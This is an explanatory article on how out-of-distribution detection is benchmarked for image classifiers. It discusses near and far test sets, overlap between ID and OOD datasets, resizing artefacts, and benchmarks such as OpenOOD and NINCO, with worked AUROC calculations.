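A detector may not need a neural network to separate MNIST from Fashion-MNIST. Cohen and colleagues mention a clear border around all of MNIST's digits. Xiao and colleagues scaled each product so that its longer side filled all 28 pixels, so nearly every garment should touch two opposite edges of the frame. A rule that rejects any image with a visible pixel in its outermost rows or columns should therefore catch most of the clothing and accept nearly all the digits. This is an inference from how the datasets were built, and finding the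 exact AUROC would require running the rule on the images. If it were near 0.99, a network's 0.99 on the same test would be weak evidence that the network recognises unfamiliar objects.

### Grey photographs and the RBF network

For the third OOD set, Barbu and Mou turned the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images grey and shrank them from 32 to 28 pixels square. Unlike the letters and clothes, these photographs generally have no black background, so the total input to the network is much larger than it is for a few white strokes. The photographs mostly didn't get high scores, although Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs to ReLU networks might suggest that bright, busy images would. The ordinary network's AUROC was 0.996 in Hein and colleagues' experiment and 0.995 in Barbu and Mou's, which leaves even less room for improvement than Fashion-MNIST does.

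The exception was the RBF network in Barbu and Mou's comparison, which had an AUROC of only 0.899. Its standard deviation over ten runs was 0.040, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.013, so chance can't explain a gap of almost 0.1.

This is strange at first, because an RBF network is supposed to become unsure far from its training data. Hein and colleagues' theorem on RBF networks shows how far is far enough. Suppose each neuron's response is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from its centre and a smaller γ makes the neuron wider. Let K be the number of classes, and let W be the largest total difference between the output weights of any two classes. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K as long as the distance r to the nearest centre satisfies

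r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(W / ln(1 + Kε)).

For ten classes, W = 10 and ε = 0.01, which keeps every probability between 9% and 11%, the required distances are as follows.

| γ | Distance required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 21.6 |

Barbu and Mou's RBF neurons learn their widths during training. Training uses only digits, which wide neurons may classify well, so the neurons don't have to become narrow. If γ ends up small, the guarantee applies only at a great distance. That distance is also measured between features, and convolutional layers trained only on digits may give a photograph features close to some digit's. This is probably why the RBF network did badly, although Barbu and Mou didn't test this.

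Two other distance-based methods, the CSNN and DUQ, were also tested on Fashion-MNIST. The CSNN, in which a rising α shrinks the region where each neuron responds, had an AUROC of 1.000. DUQ, which uses a length scale that the researcher fixes before training, had 0.978. DUQ scored higher on EMNIST, at 0.988, even though letters are much more like digits than photographs of clothing are.

Researchers still use these small datasets to try out unusual architectures, as Khanna and colleagues did in 2025 with their four-layer RBF network. It had an AUROC of 0.95 on Fashion-MNIST, where an ordinary CNN gets 0.989, which suggests a weakness in the network or its training. A result of 0.99 would have been little evidence of how well it would do on photographs.

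## CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as near and far test sets

OOD detection is much harder on colour photographs than on MNIST digits. When Barbu and Mou trained a plain CNN on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.860. With the two datasets swapped, it was 0.750. SVHN, a set of house-number images, was slightly easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.899 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.781 for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

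CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are near-OOD for each other because their images look alike and show similar things. Both contain 32×32-pixel colour images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, and most images show a single animal or object. The datasets share no classes, but many of their classes are closely related. For example, CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, while CIFAR-10 includes only big trucks in its truck class and excludes pickups from its automobile class. Pickup trucks are therefore a new class for a CIFAR-10 classifier, even though its training images show similar wheels and cabs.

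SVHN is far from both CIFAR datasets because neither has a class for digits. All three contain colour images 32 pixels square, so SVHN differs mainly in content. For the plain CNN, SVHN was only slightly easier to detect than the other CIFAR dataset, with AUROC higher by 0.039 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.031 for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

### Why the two directions differ

CIFAR-10 classes are much more likely to have a close relative in CIFAR-100 than the reverse. By a rough count, six of CIFAR-10's ten classes have one: automobiles and trucks (pickup trucks, buses), dogs (wolves, foxes), cats (leopards, tigers), and deer and horses (cattle). Only about 15 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes have a close relative in CIFAR-10. Most of the rest, such as apples, clocks, roses and chairs, resemble nothing in CIFAR-10.

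The AUROC on a mixed OOD set is the average of the AUROCs on its parts, weighted by their sizes. Suppose a detector gets 0.70 on related classes and 0.90 on unrelated ones, whether it was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Its AUROC is 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.87 when it is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, and 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.78 the other way. The 0.70 and 0.90 are invented, but the example shows that the difference in the share of related classes could produce most of a gap like the real one.

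The number of classes also affects detectors that use the highest class score. With more classes, an unfamiliar image is more likely to get a high score from at least one of them. If each class had an independent 1% chance of responding strongly to a given image, at least one would do so 10% of the time with ten classes and 63% of the time with a hundred. Real classes aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller. More classes also lower the scores of familiar images. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maples, oaks and willows, and a classifier that splits its probability among them gives its top class a low probability.

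That hesitation also causes errors. The plain CNN misclassified 5.99% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 26.18% of the CIFAR-100 ones. If the misclassified images score like OOD images, they lower the AUROC just as overlap does. With e as the error rate and A as the AUROC for the correctly classified images alone,

AUROC = (1 − e)A + e/2.

Solving for A gives 0.883 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.839 for the CIFAR-100 classifier, so the gap shrinks from 0.110 to 0.044. Under this assumption, the classifiers' mistakes would account for 60% of the asymmetry. The true share is smaller if misclassified images still tend to score higher than OOD images.

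These explanations overlap, because having more classes, and more similar ones, also makes the CIFAR-100 classifier less accurate. Accuracy can't fully explain the AUROC results, though, because the CSNN for CIFAR-100 made more errors than the plain CNN but had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10.

### How the near and far labels arose

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, criticised the practice of pairing one whole dataset with another. Two datasets usually differ in style (camera, cropping and resolution) as well as in content. A detector can get a high AUROC by responding to style without recognising any new objects, so researchers who compare detectors this way end up favouring the ones that respond to style. Ahmed and Courville preferred to hold out some classes of a dataset and train on the rest, which keeps the style constant.

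Pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is a compromise, since it uses two whole datasets with nearly the same style. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens et al., 2020) proposes a measure of how close two such datasets are.

1. Train several classifiers on the classes of both datasets together, and average their probabilities.
2. For each OOD test image, add up the probabilities of all the ID classes.
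3. Average these sums over the OOD images and take the logarithm.

The confusion log probability is the natural log of the average probability that the classifiers assign to the ID classes when shown OOD images. An average of 2% gives −3.9, and an average of 0.001% gives −11.5. A value closer to zero means that the classifiers confuse the datasets more often, so the pair is nearer. Swapping the ID and OOD datasets can change the value, because the probability that a CIFAR-100 image is assigned to a CIFAR-10 class needn't equal the probability that a CIFAR-10 image is assigned to a CIFAR-100 class. The measure also requires labelled examples of the OOD classes, so it can describe a benchmark but can't help a user who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect.

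*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) raised the best AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set from about 0.85 to over 0.96. It used larger models, vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains millions of photographs in about 21,000 categories.

### The best recent results, and a suspicion about image size

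Progress since then has been slower, partly because little room for improvement remains. *ScientistTwo* (2026), which presents an autonomous AI research system, reports 0.975 for the same pair, one of the highest recent figures. The system's detector builds on an earlier one called X-Maha, which also uses a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-100 classifiers.

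| OOD images | New detector | X-Maha, as published | X-Maha, rerun by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9751 | 0.9647 | 0.9591 |
| SVHN | 0.9989 | 0.9950 | 0.9925 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.9998 | 0.9980 | 0.9977 |
| Textures, LSUN, Places365 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

On CIFAR-10, the new detector's FPR@95 was 12.6%, compared with 19.5% for the published X-Maha and 22.3% for the rerun. The improvement in AUROC is 0.010 or 0.016, depending on which version is the baseline. An earlier finding, mentioned in the results, was that the detector's components added no value, which suggests that the design went through several rounds. If those rounds used the same six test sets, the AUROC of 0.975 is probably a little optimistic. The pretraining photographs also include trucks, frogs and other CIFAR-10 subjects, so the network has already seen such objects even though they are not among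 the classifier's labels.

The Tiny ImageNet result is strange because its pictures show everyday objects and animals, much like CIFAR-100's, yet the detector separates them almost perfectly and does far worse on CIFAR-10. Image size may explain this. A vision transformer usually takes images about 224 pixels wide, and enlarging a 32-pixel picture to that size blurs it. Tiny ImageNet's originals are 64 pixels wide, and those of Places365 are larger still, so they stay sharper. The detector does worst on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose originals are as small as CIFAR-100's. It may be separating sharp images from blurred ones, which is what Ahmed and Courville warned about.

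*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) controls for image size by shrinking every image to the smallest original size among the datasets, which is 32 pixels for CIFAR and SVHN, before enlarging it for the network. Even so, larger versions of DINOv3, a pretrained image model from Meta, separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than smaller ones, so the benefit of pretraining for this pair doesn't come just from image size. Running the X-Maha comparison with the same resizing would show how much the near-perfect Tiny ImageNet result depends on image size.

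### OpenOOD

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned the near and far groups into a standard benchmark in *OpenOOD*. They complained that some researchers reported results only on datasets where their methods did well, that preprocessing differed between papers, and that scores on some tests already exceeded 99%. Their software ran 35 methods on nine benchmarks. Four of the nine split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, as Ahmed and Courville preferred. One of these uses six CIFAR-10 classes for training and all ten for testing, and another splits the CIFAR-100 classes in half.

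Zhang and colleagues followed in 2023 with version 1.5, which dropped MNIST as an ID dataset and added much larger tests on ImageNet.

| | Version 1 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ID datasets for OOD detection | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of it |
| Near-OOD for a CIFAR dataset | The other CIFAR, Tiny ImageNet | The same |
| Far-OOD for a CIFAR dataset | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Textures, Places365 | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
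| Methods | 35 | Nearly 40 |
| Positive class | ID | OOD |

The last row matters for the FPR@95, which the version 1 paper defines as the share of OOD images that are accepted and the version 1.5 paper defines as the share of ID images that are rejected.

The meaning of "near" also changed. Yang and colleagues call a dataset near if it differs from the training data only in content, and far if it also differs obviously in style. They therefore count Fashion-MNIST as near-OOD for MNIST, because both have the same plain background, even though clothes and digits are unrelated. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues consider both content and low-level appearance. For ImageNet, whose classes are too varied for a division by meaning, they use how well existing detectors perform on each dataset. Near sets are therefore harder than far ones on ImageNet partly because they were chosen that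 way.

#### Overlap and tuning

Both versions remove OOD images that show a training class. In version 1, Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images for the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 2,502 for the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Tiny ImageNet's test set has 10,000 images, so if those 2,502 had been kept, about a quarter of the set would show CIFAR-100 classes, and the AUROC ceiling would be 0.875.

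Researchers using version 1.5 must use its separate tuning images both to choose among a network's training checkpoints and to adjust a detector's settings. Zhang and colleagues supply another set of images for methods that train on OOD examples. For the CIFAR benchmarks, these images come from 597 categories that are related to Tiny ImageNet's but separate from the ones tested.

#### No method wins everywhere

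In version 1, Yang and colleagues found that simple preprocessing methods, which alter the training images, could score best. Post-hoc detectors were generally no worse than methods that need special training, and training on extra OOD data brought no clear benefit. After a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single method is best on every dataset, but that altering the training images usually helps.

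Zhang and colleagues also tested "full-spectrum detection", in which the ID test set includes familiar objects with an unfamiliar look, such as a blurry photograph of a dog. A good detector should accept the dog and still reject new objects. All the detectors did significantly worse on this than on the standard test. The test directly checks for the problem Ahmed and Courville raised, since a detector loses points if it rejects anything with an unusual style.

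*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) compares ways of training the classifier. On CIFAR-10, triplet training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away, had the best near-OOD AUROC, at 0.889. On CIFAR-100, ordinary cross-entropy training was best, at 0.809, while triplet training scored 0.770. Triplet training also gave a much less accurate CIFAR-100 classifier, which labeled 69% of the test images correctly.

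*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a baseline that supplements the top softmax probability with stored feature centroids. The baseline had a higher AUROC than the softmax probability alone on every OOD set for both CIFAR classifiers, except when CIFAR-100 was the ID set and CIFAR-10 the OOD set. Its average AUROC doesn't show that it did worse on this pair, the best-known one for near-OOD detection.

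The highest published averages for small networks without outside pretraining have also risen slowly. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) makes an ensemble from one trained network by altering it in ways that mostly preserve its predictions on familiar images. For CIFAR-10, it reports 0.916 on near-OOD images and 0.951 on far-OOD images, just ahead of five separately trained networks at 0.911 and 0.946. The near-OOD figures aren't directly comparable with Barbu and Mou's 0.860, because OpenOOD averages results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

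### When the far sets aren't easier

For an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, the near sets are no harder than the far ones. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch*, the top softmax probability had AUROCs of 0.785 and 0.821 on the near sets and 0.761 to 0.792 on the four far sets. In the comparison of training objectives, cross-entropy training gave 0.809 on near sets and 0.805 on far ones. OpenOOD's public leaderboard nevertheless emphasises the near sets, and *BootOOD* (2025) reports only near-set results, on the grounds that researchers widely regard near-OOD as the hardest case.

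A network trains on many small photographs of objects, so its response to a slightly different object is fairly predictable. The network sees no digits or textures in training, and ordinary training doesn't force its confidence down on them. The variation between training runs fits this explanation. The standard deviation over three networks was 0.001 and 0.002 on the two near sets, but 0.023 and 0.011 on MNIST and SVHN, the first two far sets. Barbu and Mou's plain CNN for CIFAR-100 also varied much more on SVHN (0.035) than on CIFAR-10 (0.002).

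A far set is a useful test of whether a method prevents severe overconfidence, even if a person would easily recognise its images as new. Researchers also need more training runs to tell whether small differences on a far set are meaningful. If they report only near-OOD results, they can't tell whether their method fails on far images such as the house numbers in SVHN.

### Grading the shift instead of sorting it into two bins

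In OpenOOD, an image's label determines whether it is OOD. Zhang and colleagues formally define OOD over pairs of images and labels, so a photograph of a bus is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier even if the bus looks like a truck.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that class labels are a poor guide to whether an image is out-of-distribution. A benchmark may treat "African bush elephant" as new to a classifier trained on "African elephant", or treat an "athlete" as new even though the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is a training class. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand someone can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. They propose measuring how far each image is from the training data instead of dividing images into in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

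They do this with CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers.

1. Write short texts that combine a subject with a style, such as a kind of animal and "a blurry photo".
2. Pair each text with one that changes only the subject and one that changes only the style.
3. Train a rotation of CLIP's numbers so that the first half responds mainly to the subject and the second half mainly to the style.
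4. Apply the same rotation to images. The distance from a test image to the nearest ImageNet image in the first half is its semantic shift, and the distance in the second half is its covariate shift.
5. Divide each kind of shift into eight levels, which gives 64 groups of test images.

The method learns the separation from text, so it needs no style labels for the images. Long and colleagues graded images from ImageNet-21K in this way and tested detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each kind of shift, they fitted a line to the AUROC across the eight levels. Their sensitivity measure is the absolute value of the line's slope, in hundredths of AUROC per level.

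| Detector | Change per semantic level | Change per covariate level |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 6.64 | 2.18 |
| Top softmax probability | 5.59 | 1.95 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 1.73 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 0.46 |
| DICE | 4.52 | 1.29 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 1.98 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.83 |

When detectors used the top softmax probability as the score, AUROC rose by 0.0559 per step, or 0.39 over the seven steps from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. The same detector could therefore look much worse on a near test set from one end of this scale than on a far test set from the other. Changes in style mattered less, and for nearly all the detectors, larger ones made new objects slightly harder to detect.

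GradNorm (which uses the size of the network's gradients) and RankFeat hardly responded to content. Long and colleagues suggest that these detectors rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture. If so, the grading leaves out features that some detectors use.

They repeated the test on generated pictures with stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs. Many detectors did better as the style became more extreme, probably because the style was unfamiliar. Most also did better on generated pictures than on real ones when the semantic shift was small. A benchmark built from generated images could therefore make a detector look better at detecting new objects than it is.

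Long and colleagues treat high semantic sensitivity as desirable, which is questionable. Sensitivity is a slope, so it would be zero both for a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1 at every level, and for a detector stuck at 0.5. The slope shows what a detector responds to, but the AUROCs themselves are needed to judge how well it works.

### Rankings that change with the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also use CLIP to measure distance, but they sort whole datasets into near, mid and far groups. They apply a clustering algorithm to four measures of how close each OOD dataset is to the training data. SVHN falls in the mid group when the training data is either CIFAR dataset, and in the far group when it is Tiny ImageNet. Their six OOD sets contain scenes, textures and house numbers but not the other CIFAR dataset, so "near" means the nearest of those six, not a pair like CIFAR-10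 and CIFAR-100.

They compared 22 detectors on two kinds of network: VGG-13, an older convolutional design, and a pretrained vision transformer. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and Tiny ImageNet. In place of the AUROC, they mainly used the AUGRC, which averages over all thresholds the share of images that the detector accepts by mistake. They left out the ID images that the classifier got wrong. With p as the share of OOD images in the test, this gives

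AUGRC = p²/2 + p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC),

so on any one test the AUGRC puts the detectors in the same order as an AUROC computed from the same images.

For each test, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used rank statistics to find the group of detectors that they couldn't distinguish from the best one. The table lists the detectors that appeared most often in these groups.

| Distance | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
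|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, top logit, NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

The energy score, like DICE's final step, combines all the logits, and it grows with the length of the feature vector. An image far from the training data can have an unusually long feature vector and so be scored as in-distribution. CTM avoids this by using only the angle between the feature vector and each class's weights, and fDBD divides the distance to the decision boundaries by the distance from the average training image. For the transformer, the best-performing scores mostly measure how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

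Dividing the test sets into two groups instead of three hides some differences between detectors. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, OpenOOD's near and far division leaves eight detectors tied on the far sets. With three groups, the kernel PCA score leads alone on the mid sets, and the residual score and ViM lead on the far sets. The training method also affected which detectors led. Deep Gamblers, which gives the classifier an extra option to abstain, moved the Mahalanobis and residual scores into some of the leading groups for VGG-13.

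Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace these differences to the arrangement of the features. In a well-trained network, each class's features tend to bunch tightly around their average, and the output weights line up with those averages, a pattern called neural collapse. VGG-13 showed much more neural collapse than the transformer. Networks with similar degrees of collapse had similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

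They then used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network, without any OOD images. They learned the rule from VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The table gives the average gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22, so smaller is better.

| Distance | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
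|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

Much of the highlighted 55% to 80% improvement over the best fixed detector comes from trying several detectors. Each shortlist has about eight, and its score is that of the best one, which a user wouldn't know in advance. On the mid sets, a random shortlist of the same size achieves 61% of the possible reduction, compared with 75% for the predicted shortlist. The measurements still help choose detectors for similar convolutional networks, but on fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones.

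## ImageNet validation images as the unknown set and as the known set

Barbu and Mou used ImageNet's validation photographs as OOD images for their CIFAR classifiers. Most large-scale benchmarks instead use the same 50,000 photographs as the ID set for a classifier trained on ImageNet. In both cases, the scores depend on correctly identifying which photographs show a class the classifier was trained on, and researchers who checked by hand found many mistakes.

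### ImageNet photographs of CIFAR-10 classes

By a rough count, 213 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes fall under one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. More than 100 of these are dog breeds, which all fall under CIFAR-10's single dog class.

| CIFAR-10 class | ImageNet classes that fall under it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 118 | Chihuahua, beagle |
| Bird | 59 | Ostrich, albatross |
| Ship | 11 | Container ship, schooner |
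| Automobile | 9 | Convertible, minivan |
| Truck | 5 | Fire engine, garbage truck |
| Cat | 5 | Siamese, Persian |
| Frog | 3 | Bullfrog, tree frog |
| Airplane | 2 | Airliner, warplane |
| Horse | 1 | Sorrel |
| Deer | 0 | |

The count includes lifeboats and speedboats as ships but excludes canoes and submarines. It also excludes pickup trucks, because CIFAR-10 does. Other choices could change the total by about a dozen. The two datasets overlap so much that researchers have assembled ImageNet-10, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a high-resolution imitation of CIFAR-10's mix of classes.

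The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so these 213 classes contain 10,650 photographs, or 21% of the set. For that overlap, the overlap formula gives an AUROC ceiling of about 0.89, compared with 0.90 for an overlap of exactly a fifth. Barbu and Mou's CIFAR-10 classifiers had AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.869 on ImageNet, so if Barbu and Mou used the whole validation set, their best classifier was close to the ceiling.

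Correcting for the overlap would raise the plain CNN's AUROC from 0.834 to 0.924 and that of the ensemble of ten from 0.869 to 0.969. But those figures are well above the same networks' AUROCs on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which suggests the correction is too large. It assumes that ImageNet's dogs score like CIFAR-10's dogs, but they probably score somewhat lower.

The overlap with ImageNet is different for a CIFAR-100 classifier, because CIFAR-100 has no dog or bird classes. It does have classes for snakes, lizards and mushrooms, and ImageNet has several classes of each.

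### Traces of resizing

ImageNet's dog images could score lower because of the way they were resized. When a photograph is reduced from 256 pixels wide to 32, each new pixel replaces an 8-by-8 block of 64 pixels. Better software averages the whole block, while cruder software copies one pixel or blends the nearest few and ignores the rest.

If fine texture makes the pixels in a block vary independently, with a standard deviation of 16 brightness levels, averaging reduces the deviation to 16/8 = 2 and copying leaves it at 16. The expected squared difference between two neighbouring pixels is twice the variance, so it is 8 after averaging and 512 after copying. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so the gap is smaller. A program could still use this statistic to tell the two kinds of image apart without recognising anything in them.

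Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found such traces in two test sets that Liang, Li and Srikant released, which contain shrunken images from ImageNet and the LSUN scene collection. They attribute the traces to incorrect resizing and warn that simple statistics of the input can reveal it. They released corrected versions of both sets and used all four sets to test networks trained on CIFAR-10.

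CSI, their own training method, teaches a network to tell each image apart from other images and from rotated copies of itself. The table gives AUROCs for CSI, for a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, and for an ordinary classifier.

| Training | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, corrected | LSUN, original | LSUN, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, no class labels | 0.905 | 0.832 | 0.892 | 0.777 |
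| CSI, no class labels | 0.976 | 0.933 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.907 | 0.875 |
| CSI, with class labels | 0.962 | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.921 |

Every AUROC fell on the corrected sets, but by different amounts. On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier lost 0.009 and CSI with class labels lost 0.038, so CSI's lead shrank from 0.079 to 0.050. Among the networks trained without class labels, CSI's lead over rotation prediction grew from 0.071 to 0.101. The faulty images had therefore exaggerated the first lead and understated the second. If the corrected sets also contain different photographs, some of each drop may be due to that change rather than the resizing.

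Careful resizing doesn't remove the other differences in style that Ahmed and Courville warned about. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly.

Overlap and resizing traces interact. Let c be the overlapping share of the OOD set, A the AUROC on the genuine OOD images and B the AUROC on the overlapping ones, so that

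AUROC = (1 − c)A + cB.

The ceiling of 0.89 assumes that A is 1 and B is 0.5. If traces of resizing lower the scores of the overlapping dogs and ships enough to raise B to 0.8, the same detector gets 0.957. Researchers could measure B directly by using only the 10,650 overlapping photographs as the OOD set, ideally with the same mix of classes as CIFAR-10. A value well above 0.5 would show that the detector responds to the source of an image, or to breeds and models that CIFAR-10 lacks.

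### Labelling images by what they show

Jingkang Yang and colleagues proposed a different fix in 2021, a benchmark for semantically coherent OOD detection (SCOOD). It labels test images by content instead of by dataset, so an image of a truck from another dataset counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

In an invented example, a test set contains 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, 2,000 of which show CIFAR-10 classes. One detector responds only to content and makes no mistakes. Another responds only to traces of resizing, so it scores every ImageNet photograph below every CIFAR-10 image and can't tell which ImageNet photographs show CIFAR-10 classes.

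| How the test labels images | Content detector | Trace detector |
|---|---|---|
| By dataset | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| By content | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Labelling by content reverses the ranking, but the trace detector still has an AUROC of 0.92, because 10,000 of the 12,000 ID images come from CIFAR-10 and it ranks all of those correctly. With equal numbers of ID images from the two sources, its AUROC would fall to 0.75. A content-based test needs many images of familiar objects from unfamiliar sources to identify a detector of this kind.

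### Known objects in ImageNet's OOD sets

Overlap between the known and unknown sets is harder to avoid when ImageNet is the known set, because its 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as out-of-distribution only if it shows no object from any of these classes, even in the background.

- In categorical contamination, the image's own label falls under an ImageNet class. The scene collection Places has a category called hayfield, for example, and ImageNet has a class called hay.
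- In incidental contamination, the label is genuinely new but the photograph also contains a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

To measure the extent of the problem, they inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and ignored the unclear cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues later ran their 21 detectors on the full sets and on the images that passed this inspection. The last two columns give their best AUROC with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer.

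| OOD set | Share with a known object | Ceiling, 1 − c/2 | AUROC, full set | AUROC, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 0.946 | 0.983 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 0.884 | 0.974 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 0.73 | 0.921 | 0.986 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 0.927 | 0.944 |
| COOD | 38.2% | 0.81 | 0.966 | 0.980 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 0.84 | 0.833 | 0.913 |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 0.87 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
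| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 0.958 | 0.968 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Almost every full-set AUROC is above its ceiling, most of them far above, so the overlapping images can't have scores like those of ImageNet's own validation images. On Places, the same detector (ViM) had the best AUROC before and after cleaning, so the formula with A and B applies. Solving 0.946 = 0.405 × 0.983 + 0.595 × B gives B ≈ 0.92, which means a validation image scores higher than a Places image containing a known object about 92% of the time. The same calculation for Species gives 0.82.

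The strict definition is probably part of the reason. A desert road with a pole beside it contains an ImageNet class, but most people wouldn't say the photograph shows a pole, and a classifier trained on prominent objects may well give it a low score. The strict rule makes sense for building a new test set, since discarding a few doubtful images does little harm, but it gives a high figure when used to measure how many old labels are wrong.

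#### Effects on the comparison of detectors

The desert road photograph comes from a comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues of two classifiers, both using the top softmax probability as the detection score. A vision transformer identified the pole with high confidence, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 failed to identify anything in the image, and the benchmark counted its low confidence as a correct rejection. In a second photograph, the transformer identified oranges behind a fruit bat, while the ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which again counted as a correct rejection.

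Removing images that contain known objects improves the measured results and widens the gaps between detectors. With a vision transformer, removing them from the Species sample lowered the FPR@95 by 25.6 percentage points for the top softmax probability and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the Species images counted as wrongly accepted contained a known object.

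It is less clear whether cleaning also changes the order of the detectors. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L, the detector with the lowest FPR@95 changes on seven of the eleven sets after cleaning. But the cleaned samples are small, with 151 to 383 images. With 153 images and an FPR@95 of 9%, the standard error is 2.3 points, which is enough to reorder detectors that are nearly tied.

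### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a clean replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species, and others include foods and household objects. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen to help them remember the 1,000 known classes. They discarded any image that showed even part of a known object or that they couldn't decide about.

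They compute the FPR@95 separately for each of the 64 classes and summarize the results with the mean. Because a mean can hide a complete failure on one class, they also recommend publishing the results for every class. The best combination they found, the Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, still accepted most images of some classes.

| NINCO class | Share accepted | ImageNet class it resembles |
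|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

The fur seals can be recognised. A classifier trained on the full ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, identified 92% of them correctly and called only 6% sea lions. They are hard to detect as unknown because the 1,000 training classes never required the network to learn how fur seals differ from sea lions.

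The best detector also depended on the network. The Mahalanobis score often did worse with other networks. Only three scores beat the top softmax probability fairly consistently: a variant called relative Mahalanobis and two scores based on the angles between feature vectors.

NINCO includes 17 sets of synthetic images, such as plain black or white rectangles, that any detector should reject. With a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while the top softmax probability rejected them all. The Mahalanobis score did reject them with the pretrained vision transformer. Black images are a realistic input because a covered or broken camera produces them.

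### ImageNet-OOD and the removal of ambiguous classes

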